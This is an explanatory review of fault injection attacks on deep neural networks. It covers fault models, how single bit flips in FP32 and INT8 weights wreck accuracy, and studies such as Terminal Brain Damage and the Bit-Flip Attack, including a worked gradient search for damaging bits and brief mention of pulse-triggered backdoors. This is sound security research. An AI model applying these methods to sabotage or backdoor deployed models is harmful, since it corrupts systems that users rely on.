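# Fault injection attacks on deep neural networks: how the research developed and what has been shown on real hardware

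## What a fault injection attack on a neural network does

A fault injection attack on a neural network deliberately disturbs the hardware that runs it. This corrupts a stored value, a calculation or an instruction, which changes the network's prediction. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines the attack by its targets, which are the network's parameters and the parts of the hardware that carry data and control signals. Even a well-trained model and bug-free software depend on the chip executing instructions correctly. A fault attack violates that assumption, as Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2020) explain in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*.

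A fault injection attack disturbs the device that runs a neural network and leaves the input unchanged, so the network can give wrong answers even to ordinary, legitimate inputs. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) contrasts this with the better-known threat of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an intact network on an intact device misclassifies them.

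### From input to prediction

Inference is the use of a trained network on a new input, and most of it is multiplication and addition. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, write this as

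a(x) = σ(θ₀x₀ + … + θₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the θ's the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer, called activations, are the inputs of the next. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer slides small grids of weights, typically three by three, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each weight is therefore used in many sums. The last layer produces a score for each class, which a softmax function often converts into a probability. The class with the highest score is the prediction, so a fault changes the predicted class only if it changes which score is highest.

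Training fixes the weights and biases, and inference only reads them, so they have to stay in memory for as long as the device is in use. Where they are stored depends on the machine. A microcontroller, a small, cheap chip that combines processor and memory, stores the weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) counts the weights and the compiled program as flash use, and the activations, scratch buffers and stack as use of RAM, the working memory. Space is tight in both. The image classifier that Gaine and colleagues attacked has 70,914 parameters, which take up about 71 kilobytes at one byte each, or about 284 at four. The microcontroller that Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues used in a laser experiment, described in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded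 Neural Network Models* (2021), has 128 kilobytes of flash in total.

On an ordinary computer or server, the program loads the whole model into DRAM, the main memory. In the cloud, a stranger's virtual machine may share the same physical memory, as Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) describe in *Terminal Brain Damage*. Where a graphics processor does the arithmetic, the weights sit in its own graphics memory, which Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) target in *GPUHammer*. Among specialised accelerators, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB device for running image networks, receives the compiled model over the cable into its own memory and keeps activations in a separate memory on the chip, according to Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*.

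How long a fault lasts depends largely on where it occurs. Dumont and colleagues used a laser to change bits in a word while the processor was reading it from flash. The stored copy stayed intact, so a later read without the laser would return the right value. A flipped bit in DRAM stays wrong for every later prediction until something rewrites that memory, such as a reboot. Kučerák and colleagues saw the same persistence on the Intel stick after some electromagnetic pulses. Accuracy collapsed and stayed down until they reloaded the model, even when the pulse had struck while the device was idle. An operator who checks the weights only when loading them would miss such a fault.

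### The tool, the error and the purpose

The terms "laser attack", "bit-flip attack" and "backdoor attack" describe different aspects of an attack, and a single attack may involve all three. A laser is a tool, a bit flip is an error and a backdoor is a purpose. Yuce and colleagues call these aspects the injection technique, the fault model and the exploitation method, and in their account the attacker chooses all three before injecting any faults.

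The injection technique is the physical method of causing a fault. A clock glitch shortens one cycle of the chip's clock, so that circuits store a result before it is ready. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the circuits and causes the same kind of error. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the wiring beneath it. A laser beam creates a current in the silicon it strikes, though the attacker usually has to open the chip's package first. Clock and voltage glitches affect the whole chip, while a laser can single out one bit. These techniques all need equipment next to the device, but Rowhammer needs only a program running on the same machine. The program flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

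The fault model describes what the disturbance can change. Yuce and colleagues call it "an assumption on the faults to be injected". *SoK*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists the usual fault models, including the bit flip, the bit-set or bit-reset, the random byte and the instruction skip. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into 1 or a stored 1 into 0, so it always changes the stored value. A bit-set forces the bit to 1 and has no effect if the bit was already 1. The difference matters in practice because the hardware may allow only one of them. Dumont and colleagues could set any chosen bit of a 32-bit word as it was read from flash, but they never managed to force a bit to 0.

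An instruction skip makes the processor behave as if one instruction were missing, which can ruin a prediction even though every stored weight remains correct. In the program that Gaine and colleagues attacked, a loop applies the filters of a convolutional layer one at a time, and a branch instruction at the end of the loop sends the processor back for the next filter. If the processor skips that branch, the loop ends early and the remaining filters never run.

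A complete fault model must also include where and when the error occurs. Yuce and colleagues give the example of one bit flipping while an instruction executes. In an addition, the flip makes one bit of the result wrong, but in a memory load it corrupts the address, so the processor fetches a value from the wrong place and any number of its bits may be wrong.

No tool is tied to a single fault model, so the term "laser attack" gives little information about what went wrong inside the network. Gaine and colleagues caused instruction skips with both electromagnetic pulses and a laser. The pulse alters how fast signals travel through the logic, while the laser alters bits of the instruction itself. Dumont and colleagues also used a laser, but their faults occurred in data.

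In most physical experiments so far, the attacker's goal has been to cause wrong predictions. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of earlier physical attacks on embedded networks. Of its 17 entries, 15 have misclassification as the goal and two have theft of the model. An attack on predictions can be indiscriminate or targeted. For indiscriminate attacks, researchers usually compare the network's remaining accuracy with chance accuracy, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A targeted attack causes the network to give a chosen input a wrong label or a label of the attacker's choice.

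A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give the answer the attacker wants when a particular trigger appears. The network otherwise behaves normally. An attacker can use faults either to plant the backdoor or to trigger it. In one version, the attacker plants it by flipping bits of the weights, and the trigger is a pattern in the input. Hommes and colleagues instead trained the backdoor into the model beforehand, as a corrupt supplier might, and triggered it with an electromagnetic pulse during inference. The input then carries no suspicious pattern, so defences that look for one fail.

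To steal a model, which is also called extraction, an attacker uses faults to introduce a known error, compares the outputs with and without it, and works back to the weights. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, cite an earlier simulated attack, SNIFF, that recovered weights almost exactly from the effect of flipped sign bits. They also mention denial of service, where the fault only makes the system unresponsive, but note that simpler methods, such as cutting the power, usually have the same effect.

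How much the attacker needs to know depends on the purpose of the attack. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can work out in advance which bit to hit. Without this knowledge, a black-box attacker can only hope to cause damage. Yao and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that many services run publicly available pre-trained models and that other attacks can leak the weights of private ones. Their argument is stronger for a copy of a public model than for a proprietary network inside a sealed product.

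### One flipped bit in four number formats

A weight is a real number that the device stores as a pattern of bits. The format determines how an error in one of those bits can change the weight.

FP32, the usual format for training, has 32 bits: one for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction m, also called the mantissa. FP16 has one, five and ten. Their values are

FP32: v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

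FP16: v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary number between 1 and 2. The exponent works like the power of ten in scientific notation, so a few bits cover an enormous range, up to about 3.4 × 10^38 in FP32 and about 65,500 in FP16. The formulas hold for ordinary values. IEEE 754, the standard behind both formats, reserves an exponent of all ones for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result.

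Quantisation replaces these formats with small integers. The conversion, as Breier and colleagues give it, is

q = round(r/S) + Z

Here r is the real weight, q the stored integer, S a positive number called the scale and Z the zero-point, the integer that represents the real value 0. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) gives the reverse direction, r = S(q − Z), and describes the scheme used in Google's TensorFlow Lite. In that scheme, all the weights in one array share the same S and Z. Many schemes for weights set Z to 0. INT8 has 256 levels, from −128 to 127, and INT4 has only 16, from −8 to 7. Both use two's complement, in which the top bit is worth −128 in INT8 and −8 in INT4.

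For example, a fault could flip the most influential bit of a weight of 0.5. This is the highest exponent bit in FP32 and FP16, and the top bit in INT8 and INT4. In this example, the scale is 0.01 for INT8 and 0.1 for INT4, and the zero-point is 0 for both.

| Format | Stored before | Stored after | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | exponent 126 (01111110) | exponent 254 (11111110) | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |
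| FP16 | exponent 14 (01110) | exponent 30 (11110) | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| INT8 | 50 (00110010) | −78 (10110010) | −0.78 |
| INT4 | 5 (0101) | −3 (1101) | −0.3 |

Suppose the weight belongs to a neuron with two inputs, both equal to 1, a second weight of −0.3 and a bias of 0.1. The correct sum is 0.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With the FP32 error, the neuron's output is about 1.7 × 10^38, half the largest number the format can hold. If the next layer multiplies that by about 2 or more, the result overflows to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. With the INT8 error, the sum is −0.98, which ReLU turns into 0. That output is also wrong, but the outputs of other neurons in the layer can still outweigh the error.

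Most floating-point weights are vulnerable to a flip in the highest exponent bit. That bit is 0 in every FP32 or FP16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and Breier and colleagues found that the weights of their trained networks were mostly between −1 and 1. For such weights, a bit-set has the same effect as a flip. In INT8, the top bit is 0 only for weights of zero or more, so a bit-set there leaves every negative weight unchanged.

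The effect of a flip depends just as much on the bit's position within the number. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of an FP32 weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. In the INT8 example, flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by one step of 0.01. Flipping the top bit changes it by 128 steps, or 1.28, the largest change a single flip can make at that scale. In measurements by Breier and colleagues, 8-bit models kept more of their accuracy than floating-point ones, which is consistent with the direction of this arithmetic.

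Some numbers in an "INT8 network" may be wider than 8 bits. Jacob and colleagues store biases as 32-bit integers and add up products in a 32-bit register, both with a scale equal to the weight scale times the input scale. If those scales are 0.01 and 0.02, flipping the top bit of a bias would shift it by about 430,000. The result is then converted to an 8-bit activation, and the conversion clips anything outside the range, so the flip can't push the activation past the largest or smallest value the layer can represent. The library that Gaine and colleagues used, however, keeps biases in 8 bits too.

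### Three grades of evidence

Anyone can carry out the flips in the table with a few lines of code on a laptop, and much of the research consists of such experiments. In other experiments, researchers fired a laser at a working chip. Papers use the same terms for both kinds of experiment, so it helps to check how much of each attack took place on hardware.

In a simulated attack, software writes wrong values into the model without disturbing any hardware. Hong and colleagues, for example, wrote a program that flips the bits of a network's parameters one at a time and measures the accuracy after each flip. Simulation is the only practical way to try millions of bits, and it can show which errors would be harmful, but not whether any physical means could produce them. It also misses some effects of real faults. Kučerák and colleagues point out that simulated flips in weights and activations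 cannot reproduce a corrupted program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) or a disturbance that hits whichever data happen to be in transit.

A component demonstration produces a real fault in a fragment of code or memory and then simulates the effect on a whole network. *DeepLaser* (2018) is an early example in which a laser struck a chip running single activation functions, and a simulation with faults in randomly chosen neurons showed the effect on a complete network. Dumont and colleagues label attacks "simulation" or "experimental" in their table of earlier work, and they mark this one "both". The experiment by Breier and colleagues is also a component demonstration, although its errors were entirely physical. They loaded weights into a separate memory chip, disturbed it with an electromagnetic pulse, read the contents back and ran the damaged network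 on an undisturbed graphics processor. This isolates the effect of the number format, which they wanted to study, but leaves out any effect the pulse might have on a processor during a calculation.

In an end-to-end demonstration, researchers inject real faults while a complete network runs and record its wrong outputs. Gaine and colleagues did this with their skipped branch instruction. They first simulated an early exit from the filter loop, then caused it with electromagnetic pulses on the running microcontroller and recorded the predictions for 100 images. The simulated and measured accuracy curves nearly coincide, which is good evidence that the simulation is accurate. They differ because some pulses failed to cause the skip, which left accuracy slightly higher than predicted, and because the pulse crashed the board at two points in the loop.

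The grade can be hard to tell from how a paper is labelled. Breier and colleagues' overview of earlier work lists the study by Hong and colleagues with the attack type "memory fault via Rowhammer" and the platform "simulated attack". If a citation repeats only the attack type, readers may mistake the simulation for a Rowhammer attack on real hardware. A high grade also does not mean that an outsider could repeat the attack in the field. For example, Gaine and colleagues had the full source code of the inference program and timed each pulse using a signal from the target chip.

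## Where the research came from and the first attacks on floating-point weights

Reliability engineers and cryptographers had studied hardware faults long before anyone used them to attack a neural network. The engineers studied how accidental faults, caused by ageing parts, an unsteady supply voltage or stray radiation, would affect a machine's results. Cryptographers caused faults on purpose to extract secret keys. The first attacks on neural networks, in 2017, applied the cryptographers' approach to programs that many reliability engineers considered unusually robust to faults.

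### Accidental faults and the belief in tolerance

That reputation rested on experiments such as those in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), where Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla deleted a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. This technique, called pruning, is now a standard way to shrink networks. Rounding the weights or adding a little noise to them also does little harm. Hong and colleagues, who review this older work, describe the usual pattern as graceful degradation, meaning that accuracy falls gradually as the damage adds up. They cite a 2017 experiment by Qin, Sun and Vucinic on a network for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Random errors in 2,600 of the network's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%.

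The common explanation is redundancy. A prediction depends on thousands or millions of weights, so the intact ones usually outweigh a faulty one. According to *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), researchers usually assumed that this redundancy would also protect networks against deliberate faults. But some reliability studies reported weaknesses, including *An assessment of vulnerability of hardware neural networks* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2017), which found that variations in voltage and temperature can significantly affect inference accuracy.

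Two software tools from 2018 made such measurements easier. Ares, by Brandon Reagen and colleagues, puts random bit errors into a network's stored values at a chosen rate and measures how accuracy changes as the rate rises. Reagen's team checked the simulation against real hardware. They found that tolerance to errors varied by orders of magnitude between networks and between types of layer. TensorFI, by Guanpeng Li, Karthik Pattabiraman and Nathan DeBardeleben, works on programs written with Google's TensorFlow library. It corrupts the results of individual operations, such as a matrix multiplication, and counts how often the program's final output is wrong.

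Both tools measure how much harm random faults do on average, which a car manufacturer needs to know to estimate how often radiation will cause a wrong answer. But a few faults can be disastrous even when the average harm is low, and an attacker needs only one that works.

### Deliberate faults in cryptography

In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published an attack on RSA, a widely used system for signing messages, which showed cryptographers how much a single error can reveal. An RSA device holds two secret prime numbers, p and q, and its owner publishes their product N. Anyone who can find p and q from N can forge signatures, but if the primes are large, nobody knows how to find them from N in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

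To sign a message m, the device computes

S = m^d mod N

where d is a secret exponent and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Many devices save time by computing m^d mod p and m^d mod q separately, with smaller numbers, and then combining the two halves into S. Suppose a fault corrupts only the second half. The device then outputs a wrong signature S′, which has the same remainder as S after division by p but a different one after division by q. The difference S − S′ is therefore a multiple of p but not of q, so

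gcd(S − S′, N) = p

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer can find almost instantly even for very large numbers.

For example, suppose p = 5, q = 11, N = 55, d = 27 and the message is m = 2. The two halves of the signature are 3 modulo 5 and 7 modulo 11, and the only number below 55 with those remainders is 18, the correct signature. If a fault flips the lowest bit of the 7, the second half becomes 6 and the device outputs 28. The difference between the two signatures is 10, and the greatest common divisor of 10 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Arjen Lenstra soon pointed out that an attacker who knows the message does not need the correct signature.

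Attacks on other systems followed. Dumont and colleagues explain that, to attack the AES cipher, an attacker compares correct and faulty encryptions of the same data and tests guesses about the key against the differences. Faults can also make a smartcard skip its PIN check. By 2017, cryptographers had the equipment and two decades of experience with it.

In the RSA attack, any wrong value in the second half exposes p, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which bit to disturb. A neural network has no comparable algebraic weakness, and a random error in it often leaves its answer unchanged. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to work out which parameter to change, and by how much.

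### One bias or hundreds of weights: Liu and colleagues

Liu, Wei and colleagues took up that problem in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017). *SNIFF* (2020) calls it the seminal work in the field, and it was the only earlier fault attack on a network that the *DeepLaser* team knew of in 2018. The paper assumes a white-box attacker who wants one particular input to receive a wrong label of the attacker's choice, and it proposes two ways to do this.

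The Single Bias Attack changes one number. In its simplest form, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* describes it, the attacker raises the bias of the output neuron for the target class. Adding an amount δ to that bias adds exactly δ to the class's score and leaves the other scores alone. If z_c is the score of the correct class and z_t that of the target, the attack succeeds when

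δ > z_c − z_t

If a photograph of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog", raising the bias for "dog" by 3 brings the "dog" score to 7.3 and changes the label to "dog".

The attack also works on a bias deeper in the network if the activation function is ReLU or similar. With ReLU, once a neuron's sum is positive, each unit added to its bias raises its output by one unit, without limit. If the neuron feeds the last layer with weight w_t towards the target class and w_c towards the correct one, adding δ to the bias narrows the gap between the two scores by (w_t − w_c)δ. A large enough δ closes any gap if w_t is larger than w_c. In the example, weights of 0.05 and 0.03 would require a δ of more than 140. A sigmoid activation, whose output stays between 0 and 1, would block this attack because the neuron's output could rise by at most 1, which would narrow the gap by at most 0.02.

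*Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes both of the 2017 attacks as needing only slight changes to the parameters. An attack on a hidden bias does change few parameters, but Dumont and colleagues note that the value has to change severely. The attack is also conspicuous because the extra 3 points for "dog" apply to every picture the network sees, so any picture where "dog" had been less than 3 points behind the top score now gets that label too.

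Liu and colleagues designed the Gradient Descent Attack to avoid this side effect. The gradient gives the rate at which the target label's probability changes with each parameter. The attacker moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises this probability, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the chosen input gets the target label. *SNIFF* compares this to the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a standard way to make adversarial examples, except that the attack changes the parameters instead of the input. Many small changes fitted to one input affect the network's output on other inputs less than one enormous change does. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019), a later simulated attack with the same aim, reports that Liu and colleagues' 2017 method lost 3.86% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2.35% on CIFAR.

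Nearly every parameter has some influence on the result, so the basic method changes far too many of them for an attacker who needs a physical fault to make each change. Liu and colleagues therefore added a compression step that reduces the number of changes, but not by enough. According to Dumont and colleagues, the attack still needs hundreds of faults for a typical ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR10. If that count refers to parameters, the number of bit flips would be higher, because giving an FP32 weight a chosen new value usually means flipping several of its 32 bits.

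Liu and colleagues simulated both attacks. They mention lasers and Rowhammer as possible means but tried neither. They showed that changing a network's parameters can make it produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. It was still unknown whether any equipment could make hundreds of exact changes, or how much damage a cruder error, such as a single flipped bit, would do.

### One flipped bit: *Terminal Brain Damage*

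In 2019, Hong and colleagues studied how much harm a single bit flip can cause. They simulated flips bit by bit in 19 networks with FP32 parameters: eight for MNIST, six for CIFAR10 and five for ImageNet.

Their measure is the relative accuracy drop:

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

They call a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits causes a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1. For a network that starts at 98.81% accuracy, this means falling below about 88.9%.

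The researchers could test every bit only in the small MNIST networks. The largest network, VGG16 for ImageNet, has 138 million parameters, and they estimated that a complete test would take about 942 days on their cluster. For CIFAR10 they flipped only exponent bits and used a tenth of the test images. For ImageNet they also tested only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters. These shortcuts can miss harmful bits, so the ImageNet figures are probably somewhat low.

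| Network | Images | Parameters | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | MNIST | 21,840 | 50.2% |
| Same, with PReLU | MNIST | 21,843 | 99.2% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 61,706 | 46.8% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR10 | 2.5 million | 47.3% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | 47.8% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 42.1% |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 27.2 million | 40.8% |

In almost every network, between 40% and 51% of the parameters had at least one bit where a flip removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. According to the paper's introduction, all 19 networks contain parameters whose corruption removes over 90% of accuracy, but the abstract says this only of most of them. The abstract's version is safer to repeat, because a CIFAR10 network that starts at 83.74% would have to drop to about 8.4% to lose 90% of its accuracy, which is below the 10% expected by chance.

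Nearly all the harm came from flips in the exponent, especially in its highest bit. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues counted flips by direction, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. The FP32 format explains this pattern. The highest exponent bit is 0 in a typical weight, and setting it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128. The next few exponent bits are almost always 1 already, so flipping one of them makes a small weight smaller, which is close to what pruning does. A flip in the sign bit or the fraction changes a typical weight by 2 at most. In a talk on the paper, Hong gave the example of a small network in which a single flip turned a weight of about 0.35 into 1.2 × 10^38, and the network's accuracy fell to 57.52%.

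The results in the table also suggest that the vulnerable share is near one half because of ReLU. An enormous negative weight usually gives a neuron a negative sum, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the error goes no further, but ReLU doesn't block errors from positive weights this way. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, nearly all the parameters became vulnerable. When they retrained the small baseline with ReLU6, which caps every output at 6, the vulnerable share dropped from 50.2% to 1.4% without loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that very large values cause the damage. Putting ReLU6 into an already trained AlexNet, a larger network, reduced the vulnerable share to 2.8%, but it also reduced the accuracy of the undamaged network from 56.5% to 39.8%.

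Other design choices made little difference. Doubling the width of the layers left the share of vulnerable parameters unchanged, so a wider network had more of them in total. Dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered the share by at most 6.3 percentage points, because even a weight half the usual size is still extremely large after multiplication by 2^128.

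Hong and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can choose which bit in memory to flip (surgical) or not (blind), and by whether they know the model (white-box) or not. A surgical white-box attacker can succeed every time. A surgical attacker who doesn't know the model should aim for the top exponent bit of any parameter, which works in 42.1% of cases on VGG16. For a blind attacker, the estimated success rate is 42.1% divided by 32 bits, or about 1.3% per flip, and knowing the model doesn't help because the attacker can't control where the flip lands.

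Hong and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, looking for single bit flips that made a network give one chosen image a chosen wrong label while lowering overall accuracy by less than 5%. They found such bits, but fewer than the destructive ones. In the small MNIST baseline, 141 bits could each make the network classify a particular 4 as a 6. They also tested student models, which reuse layers from a public "teacher" network and train only the rest. All the vulnerable parameters in the reused layers were vulnerable in both networks, so an attacker could find them by studying the teacher.

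### How far the Rowhammer attack went

The Rowhammer part of the study was a simulation based on measurements from real memory. An earlier project had recorded which bits flipped in 12 DRAM setups, and Hong and colleagues used those records to decide which bits of a running program to corrupt. They had first built the attack on a physical machine but abandoned that version after preliminary tests because they thought results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise. Using 12 setups made the results more representative, but because the attack was simulated, the paper reports no wrong prediction caused by a physical fault.

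For the surgical attacker, they counted how many rows of memory the attacker would have to hammer before finding a usable bit flip. The median was 64 rows, with a range from 4 to 4,679 depending on the memory. At their assumed 200 milliseconds per row, the search would take between about one second and a quarter of an hour. The counts were identical for all five ImageNet networks, because each has so many vulnerable parameters that the count depends only on the memory chip.

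The blind attack was the harsher test, since flips could land in the program's code as well as in its weights. It was run against VGG16 25 times on each memory setup, with at most 300 hammering attempts per run. An average of 15.6 of the 25 runs per setup damaged the model, ranging from 24 on the most vulnerable memory to one on a much less vulnerable setup. In that single success, one flipped bit destroyed 99.9% of the network's accuracy. Only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program, which matters to an attacker because a crash is easier to notice than wrong answers. The simulation favours the attacker throughout by assuming that flips hit only the victim's own program, whereas on a real machine they might also land in the operating system or in another program.

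### Surprise, and an objection about number formats

A single error was enough to do serious harm here, even though readers who believed in natural tolerance had seen a network survive 2,600 random errors. Part of the explanation is that random tests mostly show average behavior rather than the worst case. Only about 1.3% of random flips do serious harm, so a small random test can easily miss them.

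Averages don't fully explain the earlier CIFAR10 result, though. If its 2,600 errors had been single flips at random positions in FP32 weights, about 38 of them would have been harmful, based on Hong and colleagues' figures for a network of the same size (2,600 × 47.3% ÷ 32), and a loss of no more than 5% would have been very unlikely. The errors must have been milder, perhaps because of a different number format or a different kind of corruption. Pruning and noise are milder too, since neither turns 0.35 into 10^38. The older experiments had shown that networks tolerate many small changes, and readers assumed this held for changes of any size.

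Rakin (2019) objected to the work of Liu and colleagues in *Bit Flip Attack Crushing Neural Network With Progressive Bit Search*, pointing out that floating-point weights make the attacker's job far too easy. As Dumont and colleagues summarise the argument, flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight is enough to ruin a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so success against such a network proves little about the attack method. Embedded networks commonly store their weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits.

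The objection applies equally to the main results of *Terminal Brain Damage*, which largely confirm it. A little under half the sampled parameters of ResNet50 were vulnerable, so "any random weight" is an exaggeration. But almost all of those parameters remained vulnerable when Hong and colleagues raised the threshold from a 10% loss of accuracy to an 80% loss, so an attacker choosing at random would need only two or three tries to cause a loss that large.

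Floating-point networks are still in use. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) justify a new one-flip attack partly because many deployed models still have full-precision weights. This argument is plausible for servers with plenty of memory but weaker for microcontrollers, where memory is tight.

Hong and colleagues had tested an 8-bit network themselves, as a possible defence. The share of vulnerable parameters in LeNet-5 fell from 49% to zero, meaning that no single bit flip in any of the 62,600 parameters reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. They doubted that the defence was practical, because training a large model from scratch can take a week on a supercomputing cluster. Often this training is unnecessary, since common tools can convert an already trained network to 8 bits. A more serious limitation is that they flipped only one bit at a time in one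 small network. An attacker who flips a well-chosen combination of bits might still succeed, and Rakin designed the Bit-Flip Attack to find such combinations.

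## How an attacker searches for the damaging bits in a quantised network

Random guessing is very unlikely to find a damaging combination of bits in a quantised network. ResNet-18, for example, has about 93.5 million bits of weights in 8-bit form, and there are roughly 10^94 ways to choose 13 of them. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) proposed a search that uses gradients to choose the bits one at a time. Most later attacks on quantised weights extend this search or use it as a baseline.

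### The Bit-Flip Attack

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a classifier, the usual loss on one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the desired label. The Bit-Flip Attack (BFA) works in the opposite direction and raises the loss as far as a small number of flips allows:

maximise L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t), subject to D(B̂, B) ≤ N

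Here B is the set of weight bits in the intact network, and B̂ is the same set after the attack. The network's outputs on a small batch of images x are f(x; B), and t is the target output. D is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ, so N limits the number of flips. Rakin and colleagues use the intact network's own outputs as the targets, so the attacker needs some images but not their correct labels.

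Comparing every possible set of bits is out of the question, so the search relies on gradients. An 8-bit weight in two's complement, with scale S and zero-point 0, has the value

w = S × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

and the gradient for each bit follows from the gradient for the weight:

∂L/∂b₇ = −128 S × ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂bᵢ = 2^i S × ∂L/∂w, for i from 0 to 6

Backpropagation, the standard calculation in training, gives ∂L/∂w for all the weights at once, so the bit gradients take almost no extra computation. The loss is higher with the bit set to 1 if its gradient is positive, and with the bit set to 0 if its gradient is negative. The attacker therefore flips only 0s with a positive gradient and 1s with a negative one, since the other bits already have the harmful value. Within a single weight, the top bit's gradient is always the largest in magnitude.

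Each iteration starts with a search inside every layer. The attacker ranks the layer's bits by the size of their gradients, flips the highest-ranked one, runs the batch of images through the network, records the loss and restores the bit. The attacker then searches across layers by comparing the recorded losses, and repeats the flip that produced the highest loss, this time keeping it. The next iteration computes new gradients for the damaged network, and the loop continues until accuracy has fallen far enough or the attacker has used up the permitted flips. The loop can flip a bit back later, but this happened only once in 60 runs on CIFAR10.

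The trial runs are necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a weight, while flipping the top bit changes the weight by a large amount. They take little computation, since each iteration needs only one trial run per layer.

### One iteration in numbers

Consider a tiny network that distinguishes cats from dogs, with INT4 weights and a scale of 0.1. The four bits of a weight are then worth −0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The last layer is a single neuron with three weights and no bias. Its output z gives the probability of "cat" as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For one picture of a cat, the layer receives these activations:

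| Activation | Weight | Stored bits | Gradient of the top bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0011 | +0.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0101 | +0.23 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1110 | +0.23 |

The output is z = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. The gradient for each weight is −(1 − 0.71) times its activation, or −0.58 for the first weight. Multiplying this by −0.8, the value of the top bit, gives the +0.46 in the table.

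The top bit of the first weight has the largest gradient. It is 0 and its gradient is positive, so the attacker flips it. The stored integer changes from 3 to −5 and the weight from 0.3 to −0.5. The output falls to −0.7, and the network now classifies the input as "dog". The loss rises by 0.76 to 1.10, more than the 0.46 rise estimated from the gradient.

An attacker who chose the largest weight, 0.5, would have done worse. Flipping its top bit gives z = 0.1, and the network still outputs "cat". The top bit of the third weight is already 1, so flipping it would favour the correct answer.

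The attacker now restores the bit and tries the preceding layer. Suppose this layer has three neurons, each with one weight of 0.5, and their inputs are 4, 2 and 2. The best candidate is the top bit of the weight whose input is 4. Flipping it changes the weight to −0.3 and the neuron's sum to −1.2, which ReLU replaces with 0. The final output drops to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.55. The flip in the last layer raised the loss more, to 1.10, so the attacker repeats that flip and keeps it. A real attack follows the same steps but averages the loss over a batch of images, by default 128 for CIFAR10 and 256 for ImageNet.

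### Thirteen flips among 93 million bits

Rakin and colleagues converted four ImageNet networks to 8-bit weights and counted the bit flips needed to reduce accuracy below 0.2%, close to chance. The counts are medians of five runs, each with a different random batch of images.

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 69.50% | 13 |
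| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.13% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.84% | 11 |

The best-known result is for ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1% after 13 bit flips, according to the abstract. The 69.8% is the accuracy of the floating-point original, which is slightly higher than that of the 8-bit version under attack. Flipping 100 random bits in the same 8-bit network lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, so almost all the damage comes from the choice of bits.

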